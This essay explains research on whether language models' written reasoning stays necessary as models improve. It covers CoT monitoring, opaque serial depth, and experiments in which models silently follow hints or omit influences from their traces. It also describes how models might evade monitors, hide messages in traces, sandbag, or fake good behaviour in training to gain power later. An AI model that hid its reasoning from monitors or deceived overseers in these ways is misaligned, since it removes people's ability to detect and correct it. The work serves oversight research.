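# Will chain-of-thought stay causally load-bearing as test-time compute grows?

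## Written reasoning, test-time compute and what it means for a trace to be needed

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, the leading AI companies have trained such models to write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is called chain-of-thought (CoT), and the reasoning written for one answer is called a trace. Traces improve results most in mathematics, programming and science.

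Developers also read the traces, usually with another model as the reader, for signs that a model is cheating on its task or planning something its users would not want. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can work far better than monitoring a model's actions and outputs alone. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by some forty researchers from the main laboratories and universities, warns that the opportunity is fragile and ties much of it to models' inability to do certain tasks without writing. A model that needs its text has to put something relevant into it. If it no longer needs the text, only a learned tendency to do so remains, and training can change that tendency.

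### How a written word becomes an input

Models handle text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To produce one token, the computer runs the whole network once, which is called a forward pass. The network is a stack of layers, each made of many simple connected units, and the data become more abstract as they move up the stack (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The pass produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text.

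Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which each layer can also use values from earlier tokens, but only those that lower layers computed. A result that first appears in a high layer can reach a lower one only through the token that the model writes, because that token enters the next pass at the bottom. Korbak and colleagues therefore compare the trace to working memory.

A model adding 95, 86, 98, 42, 16, 63, 58 and 34 can sum them in pairs, write 181, 140, 79 and 92, and then write the total, 492. Once it has written 181, every later pass can use that result. If it writes nothing down, it has to fit all the additions into the layers of one or two passes. The argument that hard tasks will keep needing text rests on this limit, because a model has a fixed number of layers but can write more tokens.

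### Reasoning models and test-time compute

At first people got traces by asking for them, with a phrase such as "let's think step by step". A reasoning model writes them unprompted because developers trained it on many problems with checkable answers, using an algorithm that strengthens whatever led to correct ones. In this method, called outcome-based reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the answer and the trace isn't graded. Training therefore shapes the written words, much like the network's internal values (activations), only through what they contribute to the answer.

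Traces have grown much longer as models have used more test-time compute. In experiments at Anthropic in 2023, the average trace was four sentences long. In 2026, Du, Hoyle and colleagues recorded traces of hundreds of short paragraphs, some of more than a thousand, from an open model with only 1.7 billion parameters (*Legibility is Not Interpretability*).

Test-time compute is all the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to while training. The simplest way to use more of it is to let the trace run longer. Developers can also sample many traces for one question in parallel and take the most common answer, or have a second model choose among them. The model can also use tools. It writes a search query or code, an outside program runs it, and the result comes back as more text. A longer trace and a tool call both extend a single line of work, in which late steps build on early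 ones. Parallel sampling adds lines of work without lengthening any of them, so if a problem takes forty steps that each build on the one before, every successful sample has to contain all forty.

Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy much. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) studied choices among a fixed set of options, where an answer from one forward pass takes milliseconds and a reasoned answer takes seconds. The quick answers were often wrong on arithmetic, counting and comparing dates. Always reasoning at full length gave 82.7% accuracy. A system that answered some questions directly, and stopped reasoning on the rest once one option had a high enough probability, reached 81.6% with 72% of the tokens.

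### Need, use and meaning

A trace is load-bearing if removing it or altering its content makes the answer worse or different. This definition covers three separate claims that people often conflate.

In the strongest sense, a trace is load-bearing when the model cannot do the task without it. In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) use a strict threshold for this: they count a trace as necessary when the model, made to answer immediately, gives the answer in question with a probability below 1%.

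A weaker claim is that the model uses its trace, meaning that its answer in fact depends on what it wrote. Suppose a model can give 264 + 964 = 1228 without writing any steps, but when asked to show its working, it writes 1164 + 64 on the way. If an experimenter changes 1164 to 1264 and the model then answers 1328, the answer depended on the trace, even though the model could have answered correctly without it.

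The last claim is about the meaning of the words in the trace. A trace might help because of what its words mean, because each extra token gives the network another forward pass for computation, or because the wording carries a code that no human reader would notice. Understanding the words is enough to understand the model's reasoning only in the first case.

A model may also need a trace without needing each step in it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) classifies traces by how much accuracy the trace adds and how often losing a single step matters. A trace is "genuine" if it adds more than 20 percentage points and its steps matter more than 20% of the time, "scaffolding" if it adds as much but single steps rarely matter, and "decorative" if both numbers are low. The phone-number case fits none of these labels, because the trace adds little accuracy but its steps still influence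 the answer.

### A measure of need

A simple ratio puts a number on need:

load-bearing share = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) ÷ (accuracy with trace − chance)

Chance is the score from blind guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options. The ratio is the share of the model's above-chance performance that disappears without the trace. If a model scores 90% with a trace and 30% without one, its share is (90 − 30) ÷ (90 − 25), or 0.92, so nearly all of its above-chance performance depends on the trace. If a successor scores 90% with a trace and 80% without one, the share falls to 10 ÷ 65, or 0.15, even though its traces may look exactly like the old ones.

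The ratio is unstable when accuracy with a trace is close to chance. It is also an average, so even at 0.15 there may be a group of questions the model cannot answer without writing out its reasoning. The ratio also depends on how well the experimenters get direct answers out of the model. A model trained to reason at length may do badly when forced to answer at once simply because the format is unfamiliar, and then the ratio overstates how much the model needs the trace.

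### The tests

Most tests of whether a chain of thought is load-bearing go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks.

Removing the trace and comparing accuracy tests how much the model needs the trace, and the ratio above measures this. Truncating the trace tests whether the model uses it. The experimenter cuts the trace after each successive sentence and asks for an answer each time. If the answer after the first cut already matches the final one, the later sentences did not change it. The trace changed the final answer in fewer than 10% of cases on easy school science questions and in more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

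The table gives the load-bearing share for five of the tasks, next to the truncation score of Lanham and colleagues. That score is zero when no cut changes the answer and rises as more cuts do.

| Task | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace | Chance | Load-bearing share | Truncation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 20% | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 25% | 0.06 | 0.26 |
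| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 25% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 25% | −0.11 | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 25% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

LogiQA is a real-data example of the phone-number case. Writing out the reasoning added only one percentage point of accuracy, yet cutting the trace short changed the answer more often than on any other task except AQuA. On HellaSwag, writing out the reasoning lowered the model's accuracy.

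Corrupting the trace is a second test of whether the model uses it. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The experimenters changed 24% to 20% in the model's working, and the model then computed 6% instead of the correct 7.2%. The options did not include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was listed. Paraphrasing tests whether the trace's wording carries hidden information beyond its meaning. Another model, which has not seen the question, rewords the trace, and if accuracy holds, the original wording carried no hidden information. In 2023, accuracy held on almost every task. The filler test replaces the words with rows of dots to check whether the extra computation helps by itself. It gave the tested model no gain.

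Later researchers used these interventions but recorded different outcomes. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) plant an error, cut the trace there, and make the model continue. They record whether the model follows the error, explicitly corrects it, or silently ignores it. Google's Gemma-2-9B followed planted errors in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, where it scored 86.5% without tampering, and in 40.9% on a harder reasoning set, where it scored 57.9%. On harder arithmetic, with the same kind of numerical error, it followed 64.5%. Human checkers thought the automatic scoring had overcounted on the harder reasoning set, but they found the same ordering.

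A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, followed errors far less, in at most 16.8% of cases on any of the test sets. This does not necessarily mean that its answers depend less on its traces, because a model that writes "wait, that number is wrong" and recovers is using the text to do so. How often this happened is unclear from the experiment, because the judge model's classification of errors as corrected or ignored depended heavily on its instructions. For Gemma, the share of answers that survived an error and that the judge attributed to silent ignoring ranged from 4% to 89%.

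In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the final answer from a model's activations partway through a trace. On exam questions that mostly require recall, the probes could predict it almost from the start, long before the text gave any sign of a conclusion. On graduate-level science questions, the probes for DeepSeek-R1 became able to predict the answer at about the same pace as the text revealed it. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference between easy and hard questions, in the same direction. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that an answer often settles in a single step, well before the trace ends, and that stopping there shortens traces by up to 55% with almost no loss. So even when a model needs its trace, it may not need a long stretch at the end.

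A model might also notice that its trace was edited and behave differently. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found only very modest detection, so the worry seems limited for now. Du and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the trace unedited. They let the model continue many times from each point and count how often it reaches its original answer. A step matters if adding it changes the count. This method can miss a model's need for written reasoning, because the fresh continuations contain reasoning too. A model can depend entirely on writing while no single step changes the count, because it would have written an equivalent step anyway.

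### Faithful, legible, monitorable

A trace can also be described as legible, faithful or monitorable, and each of these means something different from load-bearing. A trace is legible if a person can follow it. It is faithful to the degree that it states the real causes of the answer. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the available evidence what the model is doing, so it depends on the observer as much as on the text.

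A readable reasoning step may have no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues give two steps from one geometry solution. Both are remarks that there may be a mistake somewhere, and their wording does not show which one matters. One did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. The other, which uncovered a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

The research literature blurs the distinction between faithful and load-bearing traces. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies a later form of the filler test, which replaces the whole trace with a single ellipsis and scores the trace as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. One ellipsis adds almost no computation, so in practice this is the same as the removal test. An unchanged answer shows that the trace wasn't needed, but the trace may still have been an accurate account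 of what the network did.

The reverse case, where a model needs its trace but a reader can't tell from it what influenced the answer, matters more for oversight. Bürger and colleagues gave thyroid patients' records to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and kept only the cases where it had almost no chance of the right diagnosis without a trace. They then deleted one fact at a time and sampled a thousand traces for each version. The patient's sex had pushed the model towards the diagnosis in at least 19% of its correct answers, and an entry about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, in at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either fact a role in the diagnosis. Inserting the fact just before the answer, in traces written without it, reproduced only about 7% of the effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so the facts must have had most of their influence by changing what the model wrote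 in the trace.

The tasks were harmless, and the largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters. Still, the result shows that a trace can be needed without being safe to rely on. Bürger and colleagues suggest a narrower inference, that the text should reveal a behaviour when the model needs many consecutive passes for that behaviour in particular. A plan to get past a security system probably needs that many, but a subtle bias does not.

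A trace can also be revealing when the model didn't need it. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud. They think it accounts for an unknown part of the misbehaviour that monitors have caught so far, but they don't consider it robust. Monitoring is more robust when the model needs the trace, because the model can't drop it without losing the ability to do the task.

### Two questions in one

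Whether traces will stay load-bearing depends on which tasks we consider. We can follow the same task across successive models, or look at the hardest tasks that the best model at any given time can do.

On a fixed task, the need for a trace tends to shrink as models get larger. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of their eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a trace more often than a 175-billion-parameter model did. Boppana and colleagues saw the same tendency within the DeepSeek-R1 family, where probes could predict the larger models' answers earlier. Models can already do a wide range of tasks without writing a trace. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* estimates that this OpenAI model, when answering immediately, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human probably 15 to 40 minutes.

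The evidence suggests, however, that models do rely on their written reasoning for tasks at the edge of their ability. Jia and Mu found that planted errors did the most damage on tasks the model could only just manage. Du and colleagues found that nearly every solution to the hardest competition problems had at least one step that measurably affected the answer, while many solutions to easier problems had none.

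Both can be true at once. A model's no-trace limit is the longest task it can do without written reasoning, and its full limit is the longest it can do with written reasoning. A task stops needing a trace when the no-trace limit passes it, no matter how much the full limit has grown. The hardest tasks the model can do stop needing a trace only if the no-trace limit catches up with the full limit. In the worked example, the test on which the share fell from 0.92 to 0.15 may be replaced by a harder one on which the share is 0.92 again.

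Which question matters for safety depends on which tasks are dangerous. If the danger comes from long projects at the limit of what AI can do, the relevant measure is the gap between what a model can do with written reasoning and what it can do without it. But a particular harmful act, such as hiding a flaw in software, stays equally difficult as models improve. Once a model can plan that act without writing, its traces may contain no sign of it, even if they are still load-bearing for everything difficult the model does.

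## The case that hard tasks will keep models reasoning in text

The transformer's design is one reason to expect reasoning traces to stay load-bearing. Training can change how a model tends to reason, but it does not add layers. If the design forces long reasoning into text, models will have to write out their work on hard problems however they are trained. Korbak and colleagues write that "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks".

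The argument starts from the transformer's design, which has a fixed number of layers and can return a result from the top of the network to the bottom only as a written token. A single pass can therefore perform only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. Some problems need more of these steps than one pass allows, and parallel work cannot replace them. To solve such a problem, a model must write down some of its work.

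Values can also pass from one token to the next inside the network, but each such move takes them up a layer. A 100-layer model that answers immediately can therefore run at most 100 layers of computation in a row, however long its prompt, because a longer prompt only adds work that the model can do in parallel. If the same model first writes 10,000 tokens, it can run up to 100 × 10,000, or one million, layers in a row.

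### What a single pass can compute

Complexity theorists study such limits with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input grows and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates can take any number of inputs and compute AND, OR, NOT or majority. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets TC0 circuits count.

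William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a forward pass can compute only functions in TC0 if the network has a fixed number of layers and its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this result to work out what a trained model can still do once it loses its reasoning trace.

TC0 covers many tasks. Adding a long list of numbers, multiplying and sorting are all in it, because each breaks into parts that a circuit can do at the same time. In principle, a model can add eight two-digit numbers without a reasoning trace, and a model that needs one has not learned the parallel method.

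Keeping track of shuffled cups seems to be harder. Suppose five cups start in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first two and then moving the first cup to the end gives ACDEB, but following the same two instructions in the opposite order gives CBDEA. A circuit therefore cannot just count how often each instruction occurs. With five or more cups, theorists believe that no TC0 circuit can find the final order for instruction lists of every length.

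With a trace, the model can solve the problem easily by writing the order of the cups after each instruction. Each new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction, so a single pass can produce it. The same method works for any step-by-step calculation, because any such calculation can be expressed as a circuit of logic gates. The model can write the value of one gate per token and look up earlier values when it needs them, so a trace of T tokens can stand in for a circuit of roughly T gates. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues, and separately Merrill and Sabharwal, published proofs along these lines in 2024. If the length of the trace can grow polynomially with the length of the input, a transformer can solve problems that no single pass can.

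He and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible rearrangements, where a blind guess is right 1.7% of the time. Models that wrote the running result after each instruction scored 100% on lists of up to 128 instructions. When the experimenters replaced the finished trace with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer also relied on their traces, scoring 71% to 80% with them and under 2% without them.

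Models that had to answer immediately could follow a list of up to about 8 instructions with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. A trace that skipped some of the intermediate results did not help.

He and colleagues also prove that no constant-depth procedure can write a successful trace for such a problem, even approximately. If one could, that procedure plus a final pass to read off the answer would solve the problem at constant depth, which contradicts the limit. So developers cannot compress the reasoning for an inherently serial task into a handful of tokens, however they train the model. But the proofs would also hold for a trace written in a private code that people cannot read.

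### Opaque serial depth

These theorems sort problems into classes but give no number for any actual model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) provides one, called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can run without passing through something a person can read.

Calculating this depth starts with redrawing the network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth is the number of operations on the longest path from one readable point to the next, where tokens count as readable. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because the circuit can add them in pairs. For example, suppose a network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and then sets negative values to zero, which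 is 2 operations in a row. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and sets negative values to zero, which is 4. The output multiplies and then adds four numbers in two rounds, which is 3, so the depth is 9.

Strictly, the definition refers to the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. It excludes enormous circuits, because a giant lookup table could otherwise replace any calculation. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds.

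For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bounds on depth run from 4,490 operations for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Filling the largest model's context window of about 131,000 tokens adds only 340 operations to the depth. By contrast, writing a trace of 10,000 tokens could give the same model a chain of more than 100 million operations, with a readable token at least every 11,662 operations.

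*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets a more specific standard for what counts as readable. The model must have first learned to produce its tokens by imitating text or other media that people understand, and developers must not have added symbols without a human meaning or retrained the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. By this standard, no open model that reasons in text has an opaque serial depth above 17,000.

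Depth has also grown slowly. In open models it rises roughly with the fourth root of active parameters, the number used per token. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and active parameters grow with the square root of compute, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 1.22, a year, doubling every three to four years. Developers have instead increased the total depth of computation by letting models write more, as the argument predicts.

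The individual figures are less certain than they look. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half the earlier bound, because they count more complex operations as one step. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese open model, about 12,200 steps come from a routine that repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers and could not carry any reasoning. The figures also depend on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that refines a whole block of text over many rounds. The model's depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the information passed between rounds is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if people can interpret it. The measure is therefore better for comparing designs than for predicting what a particular model can do without readable reasoning.

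A model with low depth can still produce an unreadable trace. Sheffield and colleagues count a trace as text even if training has made it garbled, so that developers can calculate depth before they train a model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier OpenAI models, and it is unclear why. Sheffield and colleagues think it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its predecessors, while OpenAI's chief scientist puts its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that feed activations back into the network could raise depth much further, and the argument from architecture does not cover them.

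### Hints that take work to use

If the argument is right, it should be hard for a model to hide an influence that takes substantial computation to act on. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (July 2025). Earlier researchers had added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that models often followed a hint, even a wrong one, without mentioning it. Emmons and colleagues objected that such hints were too easy to use, because a model can copy a letter in one pass and then write a justification for it.

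Researchers gave Google's Gemini models graduate-level science questions with no hint, a simple hint that stated an answer, or a complex hint that the model had to decode. For example, a complex hint might give the answer as the letter (D × V + X) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. That is (3 × 21 + 23) mod 4 = 2, or C. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They chose the answer in a complex hint about as often as they would have without any hint, and when they did follow one, they decoded it openly in their written reasoning.

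In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Arav Dhoot (2026) repeated the test on 11 models from six families, giving each model 60 questions it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. With simple hints, the rate of silent following exceeded the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and by 38 points for GPT-5.5, with the other models in between. With complex hints, the largest excess was 5 points, for Qwen3-32B. Selecting questions this way roughly halved the apparent rate of following complex hints on Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because some models had reached the hinted answer by getting the question wrong on their own.

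These numbers fit the argument but do not fully establish its explanation. The experiment cannot show whether a model ignores a complex hint because it cannot decode it silently or because it is less inclined to cheat once it starts reasoning about the hint. In a second experiment, Dhoot used five kinds of coded hint at three levels of difficulty and measured how much each model needed its trace to decode them. Without a trace, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could do multi-digit multiplications that most of the other models could not. But no model concealed its use of a hint in more than 30% of the cases where it followed one, on any task, including tasks it could do without writing. Dhoot found little or no correlation between how much a model needed its trace and how often it concealed a hint. So part of the openness comes from habit, and training against monitors could remove it.

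In a more adversarial version of the test, researchers look for prompts that help a model avoid detection. Emmons and colleagues tried this, as did Deng, Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in August 2025. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both groups used tasks on which the model could do well only with a reasoning trace, and the models struggled to evade the monitor without losing performance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning towards evasion would remove this difficulty, since transformers can in theory hide a calculation undetectably inside ordinary-looking text.

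The argument that hard tasks keep models reasoning in text depends on how hard the hidden reasoning is, and the difficulty of the visible task is a poor guide to that. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) found that traces were less faithful on average on harder questions, and that unfaithful traces were substantially longer than faithful ones. This is weaker evidence against the argument than it first appears, because a harder question did not make the hint any harder to use. A model facing a difficult physics problem can still take the hinted answer letter from the prompt in one pass, and it has more reason to do so. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper made a similar point, resting their hopes on reasoning that is itself serially deep, such as working out that complying during training would protect a model from being modified.

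### How far the theorems reach

The belief that TC0 circuits cannot track five cups depends on the assumption that TC0 differs from NC1, a class whose circuits can get deeper with the logarithm of the input's length. The cup problem is among the hardest in NC1. If the two classes were the same, a constant-depth circuit for the cups would exist. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (January 2026) describes the question as a fundamental open problem.

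Widely shared assumptions like this can turn out to be wrong. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported that OpenAI published a proof in October 2026 that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Researchers had relied on this hypothesis since 1999 to show that many other problems are hard. The proof does not settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

Even if the two classes turned out to be equal, models would not necessarily benefit, because they would still have to learn the shallow circuit. He and colleagues tested a related problem for which such a circuit is known to exist, and their models without traces reached only 25% on lists of 128 instructions because training did not find it. Another version of the theory needs no unproven assumption. If a model stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits, the relevant class is AC0, which has no majority gates. Mathematicians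 proved in the 1980s that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether a long list contains an odd number of ones.

A second objection is that the usual theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a circuit that is right on every input, but a model that failed on one input in a billion would be good enough for most purposes. For the cup problem, He and colleagues answer this with a result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, which shows that constant-depth circuits do no better than guessing on sufficiently long random lists. The result does not extend to ordinary tasks, and nobody knows how well a shallow circuit could do on those.

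A task may have to be very long before a model needs to write out its steps. A model could combine instructions for rearranging cups in pairs before applying any of them. A list of 1,024 instructions would shrink to 512, then to 256, and after ten rounds to a single instruction. A network with 100 layers has room for many more than ten rounds, so in principle it could handle very long lists without writing anything. The small models may have learned part of this method, since each doubling of their layers multiplied the length they could handle by almost four. Following the list one instruction at a time would only have doubled it.

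Larger general-purpose models fall far short of this limit. He et al. posed the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a reasoning trace, none scored above 3% on any length from 4 to 16 instructions. With a full trace, the largest reached 62% on 4 instructions and 29% on 8. On mathematics benchmarks, replacing the trace with filler lowered open reasoning models' scores by 52 to 82 percentage points. Present models therefore need their traces even for problems well within the theoretical limit of a single pass, so better training could reduce that need without any change of architecture.

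Planning is more likely to stay serial at realistic sizes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, under widely believed conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth cannot solve a standard form of planning in which actions have partly random outcomes. If those conjectures hold, no shortcut like combining instructions in pairs would solve this problem in general. A model may still handle small cases in one forward pass, or reuse a plan learned in training when the situation is familiar.

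Most of what people ask of models does not require long chains of dependent steps, so the argument matters for safety only if dangerous tasks do. Sheffield and colleagues think many of them seem to, including setting up an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company and behaving well in training to gain power later. They argue that a model can consider many strategies in parallel but may eventually have to develop one and revise it as problems appear. They do not measure how many steps this takes. They also point out that a shallow model could learn skills from a deeper one that it could not have worked out alone, including ways to hide messages in its trace.

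### Needed traces that leave out the influence

The complexity results show that the model had to write something to solve a hard task, but they don't show that any particular fact will appear in the trace. The model can leave out the reason for a quick decision, just as someone who needs paper to do a year's accounts can decide to overlook an invoice without writing down why.

The thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues measured this kind of failure. The patient's sex and an entry about thyroxine swayed the model's diagnoses, but the model rarely mentioned either. The researchers compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with a fact in the record and with that fact deleted. The drop, divided by the original rate, is the minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced. If a model is right in 50% of traces with the fact and 40% without it, the share is (50 − 40)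 ÷ 50, or 20%.

A second model then read each trace and judged whether the reasoning used the fact or only repeated it from the record. The monitorability score is the share of correct traces that openly use the fact, divided by the smallest share that the fact must have influenced, and capped at 1. If 2% of traces in the example above openly used the fact, the score would be 0.1. The scores for sex and the thyroxine entry were close to zero. In another medical task, with 48 possible illnesses, the patient's age and sex also scored far below 1. The researchers checked 498 of the second model's labels by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of them on each dataset.

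A model that claimed every fact as an influence would get a perfect score, so a high score does not prove that a trace is honest, though a low score is still informative. The score also describes many traces together, so it cannot show which individual diagnosis a fact changed.

Bürger and colleagues explain that a trace the model needs can still hide an influence, because the model may need the text for only part of its reasoning. For example, it might need the trace to convert laboratory values into familiar units, then take the patient's age into account in a single pass. It would then need the text to reach the diagnosis but not to use the age. Alternatively, a fact such as age may slightly affect many steps that are mostly about something else. The thyroid results fit this second explanation better, since adding the fact at the end reproduced little of its effect. In both cases, the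 model does not spend a long run of passes on the fact itself.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a trace can omit an influence without any attempt at concealment, because nothing in training rewarded mentioning it. Outcome-based training favours text that helps the model reach the right answer, such as a unit conversion. A remark that a patient's sex is making one diagnosis seem more plausible does not help in this way unless the model has to use the patient's sex in a calculation.

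*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, argues that a trace that omits something may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A network computes many things in parallel, and a trace written as a sequence of sentences must leave most of them out. Zaman and Srivastava found that models mentioned hints much more often with a larger generation budget, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. Their argument is a fair reply when a short limit caused the omission. It is less convincing for the thyroid results, where the omissions persisted across very large samples of traces. An incomplete trace can also have the same consequence as a misleading one for someone trying to oversee a model.

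The remaining argument is narrower than the original claim. Bürger and colleagues think that Emmons and colleagues very probably tested behaviour that needs many consecutive passes, which would explain why the monitors in that study succeeded where the thyroid traces failed. Even for such behaviour, they expect traces to reveal it only while developers do not train against the monitor, the model has little control over what it writes, and the text stays legible. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, might not need many passes, because choosing a wrong answer can take little computation. Bürger and colleagues leave to later work the question of how much written reasoning dangerous behaviour needs.

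## The case that visible reasoning will lose its role

People who expect visible reasoning to lose its role argue that present models do less in a single forward pass than is theoretically possible, and that better training could narrow the gap. This view is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' argument that hard tasks require thinking out loud, because which tasks are hard depends on the model. They expect more and more of the reasoning that overseers want to see to become easy enough for models to do silently.

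The most prominent person to make this case is Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company's ability to rely on CoT monitoring "is progressively diminishing". Such monitoring has been OpenAI's main way of checking whether a model's training in good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Why models might write less

Before a model learns to reason at length, developers train it to predict text. It makes each prediction in one forward pass, so improvements in prediction tend to increase what a single pass can do. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff extended earlier measurements by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the length of task models can do without writing out their reasoning has doubled roughly every year. They warn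 that a model that reasons at length without writing could conceal dangerous planning, and could drift further from human ways of thinking because its reasoning would no longer have to take the form of text.

The hardest tasks may still need text even if the length of the tasks that models can complete without it doubles every year. METR has found that the length of the tasks that models can complete by any means doubles every few months. If both trends continue, the gap between what models can do with and without writing will widen. The yearly doubling therefore supports the view that visible reasoning will lose its role for any particular harmful act, but not for the longest projects a model can manage.

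Outcome-based training is another reason to expect change. It gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable or complete, though it gives no direct incentive to hide it either. The model earns the same reward if it reaches the same answer in shorthand or with no written reasoning. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak listed four threats to monitoring: drift away from legible English, direct pressure on the reasoning trace, indirect effects of optimising something else, and a move to reasoning in activations. Activations can also carry more information than text, since a token records one choice from a vocabulary while the activations behind it hold thousands of numbers.

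Finally, written reasoning costs money and time, so companies have a reason to use less of it, which leaves monitors less to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, includes results on a set of tasks in which a model works out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts, against 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about a quarter as many tokens.

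The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that developers could easily lose the ability to monitor traces through their own choices, for instance by trading legibility for slight gains in capability. But competition would not necessarily remove the reasoning that produces the answer. A company looking for savings would probably start with the text after the answer has settled, which Scalena and colleagues were able to cut.

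### How strongly people hold the view

Pachocki's position follows from the rationale for OpenAI's original plan, which was to reward results and leave the reasoning ungraded so that training would not directly teach a model to hide anything there. OpenAI kept o1-preview's raw traces from users mainly to prevent later pressure to supervise the traces. Pachocki does not think this plan exposes bad tendencies that a model can act on without writing out its reasoning. The plan lets developers monitor the extra ability that comes from written reasoning, which corresponds to the difference in accuracy with and without a trace. As models get better at answering immediately, monitoring covers a smaller share of what they can do.

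He gives three causes for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool calls and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line between graded and ungraded text. Second, models have become better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the stage in which models learn to predict text, has made them much smarter without writing out their reasoning.

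Of these, only better pretraining makes the trace less necessary. Supervision and self-control can make a trace less informative while the model still depends on it, and changes to training might reverse these effects. Pachocki calls the difficulties "not necessarily insurmountable". He hopes to improve the traces and combine them with monitors that read a model's activations, but he expects confidence in monitoring to be a growing bottleneck for AI progress.

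The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, has moved towards the same view. Its researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues published *Loss of Oversight* in May 2026, drawing on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They expected the foundations of oversight to erode without effective intervention, and a shrinking need for written reasoning was one way this could happen. Existing oversight methods still largely worked, and the experts disagreed about whether reasoning would move into activations.

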